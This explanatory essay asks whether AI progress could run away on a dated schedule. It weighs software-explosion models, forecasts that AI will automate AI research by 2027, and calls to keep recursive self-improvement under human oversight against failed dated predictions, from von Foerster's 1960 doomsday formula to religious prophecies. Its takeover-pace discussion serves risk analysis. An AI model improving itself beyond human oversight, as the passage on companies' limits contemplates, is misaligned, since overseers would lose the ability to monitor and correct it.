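This version is probably too pessimistic. Better algorithms also let a company train the same test model with less computation, and researchers who are better at choosing experiments need to run fewer of them.

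If an AI chose experiments so well that it learned twice as much from the same computing power, Cotra's assumption implies that research would go about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), even with no extra labour. A fourfold gain would double the speed. But some ideas work only at full scale, so testing them takes a lot of computing power however well a company chooses its experiments.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has supported both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This makes a software explosion more plausible, because it suggests that a company can make a lot of progress without ever-larger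 training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies need a lot of it to discover better algorithms.

The pace also depends on what the improvements consist of. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training methods and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can filter and write training data, so this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. However, if progress depends on new information about the world, such as how a drug trial turned out, someone has to collect it first, and thinking faster won't speed that up. Their largest training run used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what companies use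 now, so the proportions could be quite different for the best models.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise its wards each time a company releases a better model. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

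METR's assessment fits that last point, since its estimate of a doubling is for well-specified tasks.

People who expect a fast takeoff have a good reply to the institutional argument. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company, whose staff already rely on AI and can adopt a new model the day it finishes training. Hospitals and courts could carry on as before while it happened, then have to deal with a far more capable system than the one they were slowly getting used to.

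They also point out that sceptics have been surprised lately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI improving its own successors.) METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

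Cotra calls the extrapolation "naive", and it assumes that nothing gets in the way. It would still be a mistake to dismiss it, because the institutional argument is persuasive about when most people would notice a change in their work or their hospital, but much weaker about how capable an AI inside a laboratory could become in the meantime.

AI companies can also decide to slow down. Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Pachocki has proposed that each company commit to limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it is better able to understand and monitor its models. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, but any such agreement would still change the speed of a takeoff, and no growth formula accounts for that.

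### From a speed to a day

Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Neither estimate indicates when the explosion would begin.

The simple formula could give an exact day only if r were known very precisely. With an r of 1.2 and a unit of one year, the formula reaches infinity after five years, and changing r by just 0.0001 moves that date by almost a day. Researchers don't yet agree on whether r is above or below 1.

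The length of the unit is just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden guess that research would run 2 to 32 times as fast once AI took it over. If one unit is a year at the old pace, the same five units would last from two and a half years to eight weeks. They would start only when AI took over the research, and that date is also unknown.

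## How have earlier dated predictions about technology fared?

Von Foerster's population formula has the same shape as the one for runaway AI research, and it gave an exact date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). The population this autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

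### The doomsday formula

The three of them collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a curve to them:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left. As it shrinks towards zero, the population grows without limit.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual, roughly (billions) |
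|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. More people can mean better farming and medicine, which can support still more people, so the growth rate rises with the population. In the notation of the AI research formula, this is an r of about 2.

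The curve fitted historical population figures well, with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they thought they could predict it to within about ten years.

The fit gave a date of 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. That range, from May 2021 to May 2032, covers about 4,000 days and is too wide to single out one. According to a *Science* report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of the range and chose a convenient Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice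 of day a joke that the science doesn't support.

### Why it fitted for decades and then failed

Researchers disagree about when the formula stopped working. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the population diverged from the formula in the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the divergence began only a few years after 1960.

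They are probably measuring different things. The formula implies an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. At first the real population was larger than the formula's and growing faster than the formula required. By about the mid-1970s it was growing more slowly than required, but it stayed larger than the formula's until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well for about twenty years after growth fell below the formula's rate.

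The same could happen with a trend in AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling on schedule, that doesn't prove that whatever drove the earlier doublings is still getting stronger.

More data wouldn't have helped much with the date either. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with modern figures. He found that this kind of growth held from about 1700 to 2000, not for all of the last two millennia, and he links it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If extended forward, the new curve reaches infinity in 2030, only about three years later than the original prediction, despite decades of better records.

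Yakovenko predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 rather than an infinite population. That already looks doubtful, since the usual estimate of the current population is about 8.3 billion, although the World Bank figures he uses run slightly lower than the United Nations' figures. The UN expects growth to continue into the 2080s.

Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. This drop happened without the "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like control on the population that von Foerster and colleagues proposed in their 1960 paper but nobody built. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half.

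### What did they mean by it?

The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, and some of the text is plainly playful. Von Foerster and colleagues ran the formula backwards and dated the first human being, a hypothetical "Adam", to 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. They probably wouldn't have drawn attention to this result if they had taken the formula literally.

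Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), written when von Foerster's paper came out, reported that he did not really believe the literal prediction and was using it to argue for birth control. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster also wanted to show that extending past data is hopeless when the system being studied can regulate itself. Rocha was an admirer writing decades later, but the two accounts are compatible.

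In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026), who has read von Foerster's papers, is less sure what von Foerster intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never dropped the act in public. When critics wrote to *Science*, he defended the paper with spirit. He drafted a withering reply to one letter, then had to rewrite it in a hurry when the editors told him the letter was a joke.

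The forecast annoyed demographers, who pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left, so from the middle of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted on Slashdot.

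Dorn's own forecast did badly. *Science* printed a letter titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and another titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Stuart Umpleby, who wrote the second letter, lists both in *Papers on World Population*. The critics were right that the curve had to break but wrong to expect it to break quickly, and someone who dismisses a steep curve in AI could be making the same mistake.

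The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October, concluded that extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances is dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, drew a different lesson. In the past, better technology fed more people, and more people invented better technology. That loop broke around 1960, when growing wealth stopped producing ever larger families. Alexander (2019) suggested in his post *1960* that AI might restore the loop, because it could turn money directly into researchers. If he is right, the failure of the population formula is little evidence about whether a similar one will work for AI, though it is still a reason not to trust the date such a formula gives.

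### Predictions about AI, in their own words

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI for about as long as the field has existed. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped write one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, published a set of ten-year predictions in 1958. Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made a broader prediction in 1965. In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed a much bolder forecast to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of a technological "singularity" in 1993. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the year it would happen, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, has given several dates.

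| Who and when | The prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1968 | Failed |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1968 | Failed |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1968 | Too vague to score |
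| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine this century | 2000 | Didn't happen, though he gave only a probability |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | "In from three to eight years", a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 | Failed, if he said it |
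| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | "I set the date for the Singularity" as 2045 | 2045 | Still open, and hard to score |
| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" next year | 2025 | Failed, on a broad reading |
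| Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than all humans combined" | 2029 | Still open, and too vague to score |

Simon and Newell were right about the first two events but predicted them decades too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1996, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s.

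Simon's 1965 prediction is much broader, and it is now 41 years overdue. Good claimed only that the event he predicted was more likely than not, so one miss is weak evidence against him.

The Minsky quotation deserves less weight than it usually gets. It comes from a colourful article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. People still repeat it as the standard example of a ridiculous AI forecast, mostly without mentioning his denial.

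Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. This is one of the better predictions on the list because he gave a window and said what would surprise him. Nobody created superhuman intelligence before 2005, so he was right about the start of the window, and the end is still four years away. In the same essay, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create it within thirty years, by 2023. That prediction is nearly impossible to score, because nobody can say whether the means existed by then until someone has created it.

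In 2002 Kurzweil backed his prediction about the Turing test by betting the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Under the bet's rules, judges interview each candidate for two hours. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes. Kurzweil looks likely to win. His 2045 date for the singularity will be harder to judge, because he describes the singularity as a profound transformation of human capability, and people could argue for years about whether one had taken place.

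Musk's deadlines have mostly stayed a year or two away. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or by the end of 2027 at the latest. Someone who keeps postponing a date can be wrong many times and then be right, which would show little skill at forecasting, but the earlier misses don't make the latest date wrong. Whether his 2024 prediction came true depends on what "smarter" means. In 2025 AI could already beat almost anyone at competition mathematics, but it still couldn't do most people's jobs.

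### The study of 95 predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) instead used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, published between 1950 and 2012, that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

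Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the middle when someone gave a range. They then calculated how many years ahead each person was predicting. More than a third of the predictions were for about 15 to 25 years ahead, whether the person was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s.

They also found little difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's. Predictions whose dates had passed looked much like those still open. They did not find support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

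Forecasters might choose a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to interest readers or funders but too distant for anyone to check the prediction soon. The study doesn't establish that motive, and a person could honestly arrive at "about two decades" by thinking that several hard problems remain and each will take a few years.

Reanalysis has weakened some of the results. AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, corrected errors in the data and divided the experts into narrower groups. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did, a disagreement that combining the two groups had hidden. AI Impacts also found that predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, and that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than people who answer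 surveys.

In 1972, two years after the *Life* article, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That now looks quite sensible, and it was much less wrong than the predictions usually quoted from that period.

The predictions that clustered 15 to 25 years ahead may also prove more accurate than their reputation suggests. Counted from 2012, that range is 2027 to 2037, which many of today's forecasters would accept. Many of them also no longer say "twenty years". Kokotajlo and Lifland currently forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027, which is about one year away, so their forecast will be much easier to check than most of the 95 predictions.

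### Forecasts that were too slow

The opposite mistake, failing to predict something that does happen, gets less attention, perhaps because nobody lists the disasters that people failed to predict. The clearest recent example comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median expert gave it 8.6%.

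In July 2025 systems from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one surprise could be bad luck. But the tournament also asked about three other AI tests, and progress on all of them also beat expectations. On average across the four questions, the superforecasters had given what actually happened a probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. These don't count as four separate failures, because one burst of progress would raise all four results together. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the tournament's near-term questions, which covered much more than AI, so the AI results don't simply show that experts forecast better than generalists.

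People who expected fast progress were surprised as well. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, whose current forecast for superintelligence is among the more alarming, put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, was closer at more than 16%, but still well below even odds.

A year before the tournament, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best AI to solve about 13% of them by mid-2022. It solved 50%, close to what they had predicted for 2025.

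In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. It took 19 years. Go has far more possible positions than chess, so Hut's reasoning was fine if computers kept playing by searching through moves as Deep Blue did. But DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that won, also learned to judge positions from human games and from playing against itself.

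Working on a technology doesn't necessarily make someone better at predicting when it will arrive. In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers both flew in December 1903.

In November 2026, sixteen months after the Olympiad result, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This goes further than anything these forecasters were asked about, and well beyond the "important new mathematical theorem" that Simon and Newell predicted.

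### What a failed date tells us

Any technology that takes a long time to arrive accumulates failed early predictions, so the table of AI predictions doesn't show that human-level AI is always twenty years away. At the end of 1996, a computer chess champion was 28 years past its predicted date, and one arrived five months later.

A small calculation shows how much the passing years should count. Suppose that in 1958 somebody gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a century, spread evenly over the hundred years. Sixty-eight of those years have now gone. If that is the only thing this person has learned, two numbers change:

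- The chance that it arrives by 2058 falls from 50% to 24%, because most of the window has been used up.
- The chance for each remaining year rises from 0.5% to about 0.76%, because the person can rule out all the years that have passed.

The failed predictions are evidence in both directions, but neither effect is large. What AI can do today is much better evidence, and someone who dismissed the last five years of progress because Simon was wrong in 1965 would be ignoring most of what is known. A failed prediction should lower our trust in the forecaster and the method more than it lowers our estimate of the event's probability.

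Lists of failed doomsdays are also poor evidence that nothing terrible can happen. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world, at least 19 of them about nuclear war, and warns that the list is very probably incomplete. Every prediction of human extinction on such a list must have failed or not yet reached its date, because otherwise nobody would be here to keep the list. We would therefore see a perfect record of failure whether the real risk had been tiny or uncomfortably large. The record is still good evidence that people who name exact days don't know what they're talking about.

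### Y2K, a date with a cause

The Y2K problem differs from everything above because its date followed from the two-digit years programmers had used to save memory. In 1999, a program that needed the age of someone born in 1960 could subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Anyone who could read the code could predict this error and the night it would happen.

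Engineers could also test the year-2000 prediction in advance. They set the clocks on spare machines forward and watched what broke. Some faults appeared before 2000. By 1997 Produce Palace, a grocer in Michigan, was suing its supplier because its tills crashed whenever a customer paid with a credit card that expired in 2000.

Governments and companies around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on Y2K repairs, and 1 January 2000 was mostly quiet. Planes kept flying and the power stayed on, but some computers failed. The system that processed pictures from some American spy satellites broke down for several days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

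People still argue about how much the spending achieved. Some, including the economist John Quiggin, think much of the money was wasted. Countries such as Italy and Russia, along with many small businesses and schools, did far less to prepare but had little more trouble than the countries that spent heavily. If the danger had been as great as the warnings suggested, some of the unprepared should have suffered badly.

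The computer scientist Martyn Thomas, who worked on the problem in Britain, disagrees. He argues that engineers fixed many faults that would have done serious damage. Countries that did little benefited from this work because they bought much of their software from suppliers who had already repaired it, and they also tended to depend less on old computer systems.

Both arguments are partly right. Testing found real faults, so some of the repairs must have prevented failures, probably including serious ones at banks and utilities. The experience of the unprepared countries suggests that it would have been cheaper to fix many other systems after they failed. The quiet New Year's Day fits both arguments, and we can't know how many repairs were worth making in advance because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

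Even though the cause was known, people could predict the exact date only for when the digits would roll over. The experts who had predicted catastrophe were guessing how much damage would follow.

An essay published by Project Syndicate mentions similar warnings that some software will fail in 2038, when its clocks overflow and start reporting negative times. Many systems store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that can't hold a number larger than 2,147,483,647. They will reach that limit at 03:14:07 GMT on 19 January 2038, and one second later an unrepaired clock will jump back to December 1901. Programs that calculate future dates can fail earlier, as a bank's might have done in 2008 when working out the last payment on a thirty-year mortgage. Engineers have already moved most modern computers to a larger counter, and the remaining risk is mainly in old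 equipment that nobody has replaced.

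## What do people do when the date passes?

Herbert Simon expected machines to do all human work by 1985, but nobody left crops unharvested because of his prediction. People have done so because of religious predictions, and historians and psychologists have studied what they did after the date passed. The common claim that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent comes mainly from a study of one small group in 1954, and recent archival work has seriously undermined that study.

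### 22 October 1844

William Miller, an American farmer who taught himself biblical chronology, got his date from the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Ryrie (2017) explains in *America's Advents* that Miller counted each day as a year, took the cleansing to mean Christ's return, and started from an order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843. Several other calculations led him to the same year, which impressed people, but he found them only after many false leads.

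Miller at first named only a year. Under pressure, he narrowed it to the twelve months ending on 21 March 1844. When that period passed, he wrote that people should consider how fallible they are. That summer a little-known preacher, Samuel Snow, announced a corrected date of 22 October 1844. That year fit the calculation better than Miller's original one, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844.

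Miller and his publicist, Joshua Himes, had doubts about Snow's date until they saw how deeply it moved believers. Himes wrote that the earlier prophecies "never made so great, and good an impression", treating the strength of people's feelings as evidence that the date was right. Some followers left their jobs or their crops, and on 16 October Himes announced in his newspaper that he was making no plans for another issue.

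Believers were distressed when the date passed in 1844. WGBH's *Maybe You Noticed the World Didn't End in 1844* (2015) describes grown men weeping like children and people questioning whether God existed. The stories of crowds in white robes on hilltops, however, seem to be mostly malicious inventions. One believer wrote to his local paper to deny that he had died jumping from a treetop into God's arms.

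The movement, which had perhaps 50,000 members, then split. Miller and Himes admitted they had been wrong. Miller warned against setting more dates, and Himes organised relief for people who had given up homes or work. Others picked new dates, including one in 1854, but Melton (1985) notes in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that after each disappointment fewer people would accept the next date. One group decided that the world had entered its Sabbath and that nobody should work. The men scolded the women for breaking this rule, but quickly dropped it when they stopped getting meals.

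The most durable answer came from Hiram Edson on the morning of 23 October. He concluded that the date was right, but that it marked Christ's entry into the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven rather than his return to Earth. Nobody could check this claim. The idea gave rise to the Seventh-day Adventists, who stopped setting dates and grew from about 200 people in 1850 to some 18 million by 2017.

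### 21 May 2011, and then 21 October

Harold Camping, an 89-year-old retired civil engineer, ran Family Radio, a Christian broadcasting network in California. He told listeners that God would take believers to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world on 21 October. According to an unnamed source in ABC News' *Harold Camping* (2011), he had predicted the end of the world 12 times, starting in 1978.

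MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (2011) reports that some followers quit their jobs or donated retirement savings or college funds, and that the campaign had more than 5,000 billboards. Robert Fitzpatrick, a 60-year-old New Yorker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements. Family Radio had assets of $104 million in 2009, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofit Raises Big Bucks for Doomsday*.

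When nothing happened in May, Camping said that the judgment had taken place spiritually and that the world would still end in October. Fitzpatrick accepted this. The Christian Post's *Harold Camping Devotee Loses Life Savings but Still Believes* quotes him as saying, "I just can't see us getting past 2011 with nothing happening."

Camping did not preach harder, though. *Doomsday date was miscalculated, says Harold Camping*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that he saw no point in warning anyone else because he believed God had finished choosing whom to save, and that Family Radio would just play Christian music and programmes until October. In March 2012, after the second date also failed, he wrote to supporters that his prediction had been sinful and that he had no evidence for another date. He died the following year.

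### 21 December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Members rehearsed a password for boarding the saucers and removed all the metal from their clothes.

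Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they describe how the saucers repeatedly failed to arrive when predicted. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had mostly turned reporters away now telephoned newspapers to share the news.

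The psychologists had expected something like this. Someone who has given up a career for a prediction finds it painful to admit that it was wrong, because that conflicts with what they have done. Festinger called this discomfort "cognitive dissonance". Explaining the failure relieves some of it, and so does winning converts, since a belief seems more plausible when more people share it. So the theory predicts that a failure can make believers more convinced and lead them to preach more.

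It predicts this only for believers who are deeply convinced, have done things that are hard to undo, and have the support of other believers. Their prediction must also be specific enough to fail, and it must fail undeniably.

### What the researchers' own notes show

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly disputes almost every step of the story. He compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time.

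The group had been preaching for months before the flood was due. Martin's messages told her to spread the news, and Laughead sent announcements to editors. The book says apparently no editor published the first announcement, but Kelly found it in a September 1954 magazine.

He also found two nearly identical visits that the book describes in opposite ways. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists counted this as part of a period with little preaching. On 18 December, after a saucer had failed to arrive, Martin spent more than an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the psychologists presented this as an example of vigorous preaching.

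The researchers interfered too. The group considered Riecken, whom they called "Brother Henry", spiritually important. On the night itself he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered with a speech about everything he had given up. His line "I can't afford to doubt" became evidence for the theory. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

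Kelly shows that the group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught under another name. The 24 books her later followers compiled neither defend nor describe the prophecy.

The case about preaching and interference is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The claim that Martin recanted is weaker. Her later statement that she never expected a physical rescue sounds more like making the prediction vaguer than admitting a mistake. Laughead suggested in the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which is close to what Edson did in 1844. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly had already argued that this doesn't count, since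 only belief in that particular prophecy would test the theory.

Defenders of the theory also point out that it no longer depends on evidence from this group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a repost of an article by the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, responds to a *New Yorker* piece on the controversy. They cite thousands of later experiments and note that Festinger never said stronger belief would always follow or would last. In a 1975 study, Christians who read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and accepted it as genuine, came to believe more strongly in his divinity.

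The dissonance experiments also have problems. In a large 2024 replication across many laboratories, researchers asked students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions shifted towards what they had written, as expected, but giving them more choice about writing made no difference, although under the theory it should have. The Harmon-Joneses argue that even the "low choice" students felt fairly free. Either way, people can feel dissonance without trying to recruit strangers, and a laboratory essay is poor evidence about what a doomsday group will do.

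### What other groups did

The best evidence on how people respond to repeated failed predictions is *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), a study of a small Baha'i sect in Montana. The sect's leaders, Leland Jensen and later Neal Chase, announced twenty dates for disasters between 1979 and 1995. The first prediction was of a nuclear war on 29 April 1980. Members built fallout shelters, and Balch and two students spent the night in them.

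This group met all of Festinger's conditions, yet its members stopped preaching. Jensen urged them to teach more than ever and brought a large box of books to hand out, but nobody took one. Still, all the members stayed for at least six months. They said that God had been testing them, or had given them more time.

Jensen and Chase behaved much more as the theory predicts. After each failure, they sent out press releases explaining why they had been right. Chase had predicted that a nuclear bomb would go off in New York in November 1992. None did, but three months later terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with an ordinary bomb. Chase then found a biblical phrase about "a season" and decided that it meant three months. In October 1994 he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

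Ordinary members gradually lost interest in the dates. They were already preparing excuses before the second one, in 1986, and they went to work the morning after it. By the mid-1990s most ignored them while still believing in Jensen's mission. One former official said they had become "desensitized".

Melton knew of no study that had confirmed the rise in preaching. He describes a Pentecostal group in which about 135 people spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out praising God, reread their prophecies, and decided that nobody had predicted an attack. Melton thinks groups usually survive because they reinterpret the predicted event as spiritual and their members look after each other.

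Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues the opposite, that the most common outcome is for the group to end. Surviving groups are easier to study, so they are overrepresented in the research. He also finds that groups relying on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than groups relying on one person's revelations. That fits the two best-known cases, since the Adventists could fall back on the rest of Christianity, while Martin's followers relied only on her revelations.

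Festinger's thesis is partly right. People who have sacrificed a lot for a date often explain the failure away, at least for a while, and leaders do so more readily than followers. His more famous claim, that they then try harder to win converts, has little evidence behind it. Most people who forwarded the blackout rumour of 17 November 2026 had given up nothing for it, so they could drop it or move to its next date without much discomfort.

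### Experts have excuses as well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 professional commentators and advisers over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he also examined what they did when they were wrong.

Tetlock asked some experts in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which the result should change their minds. Suppose an expert is 75% confident that a government is fragile. She thinks a fragile government has a 90% chance of falling within five years and a sturdy one has a 30% chance. If it survives, her confidence should drop to 30%:

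(0.75 × 0.1) ÷ (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.30

Experts who lost these bets generally lowered their confidence much less than their own answers implied they should. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

Tetlock listed seven defences they used. One was "I was only off on timing", which let someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada say that it still would. Several of the others closely resemble what Jensen and Chase told their followers.

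| After a failed prophecy in Montana | After a failed expert forecast |
|---|---|
| We miscalculated the date | I was only off on timing |
| A smaller disaster fulfilled it | It almost happened |
| God granted a reprieve | Something unforeseeable got in the way |
| We had a duty to warn people | It was the right mistake to make |

Any of these defences can be true, since some events do nearly happen and it can be wise to overestimate a danger. But they are suspect because the experts used them selectively. Experts often said they had almost been right after a wrong forecast, but seldom said they had almost been wrong after a correct one.

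### Revising a forecast or rescuing a prophecy

A forecaster can have good reason to move a date. One who spreads probability over many years should usually move the median a little later as years pass without the predicted event, and further if new evidence comes in. Someone protecting a cherished belief also moves the date, so readers can't tell from the change alone whether a forecaster is being honest.

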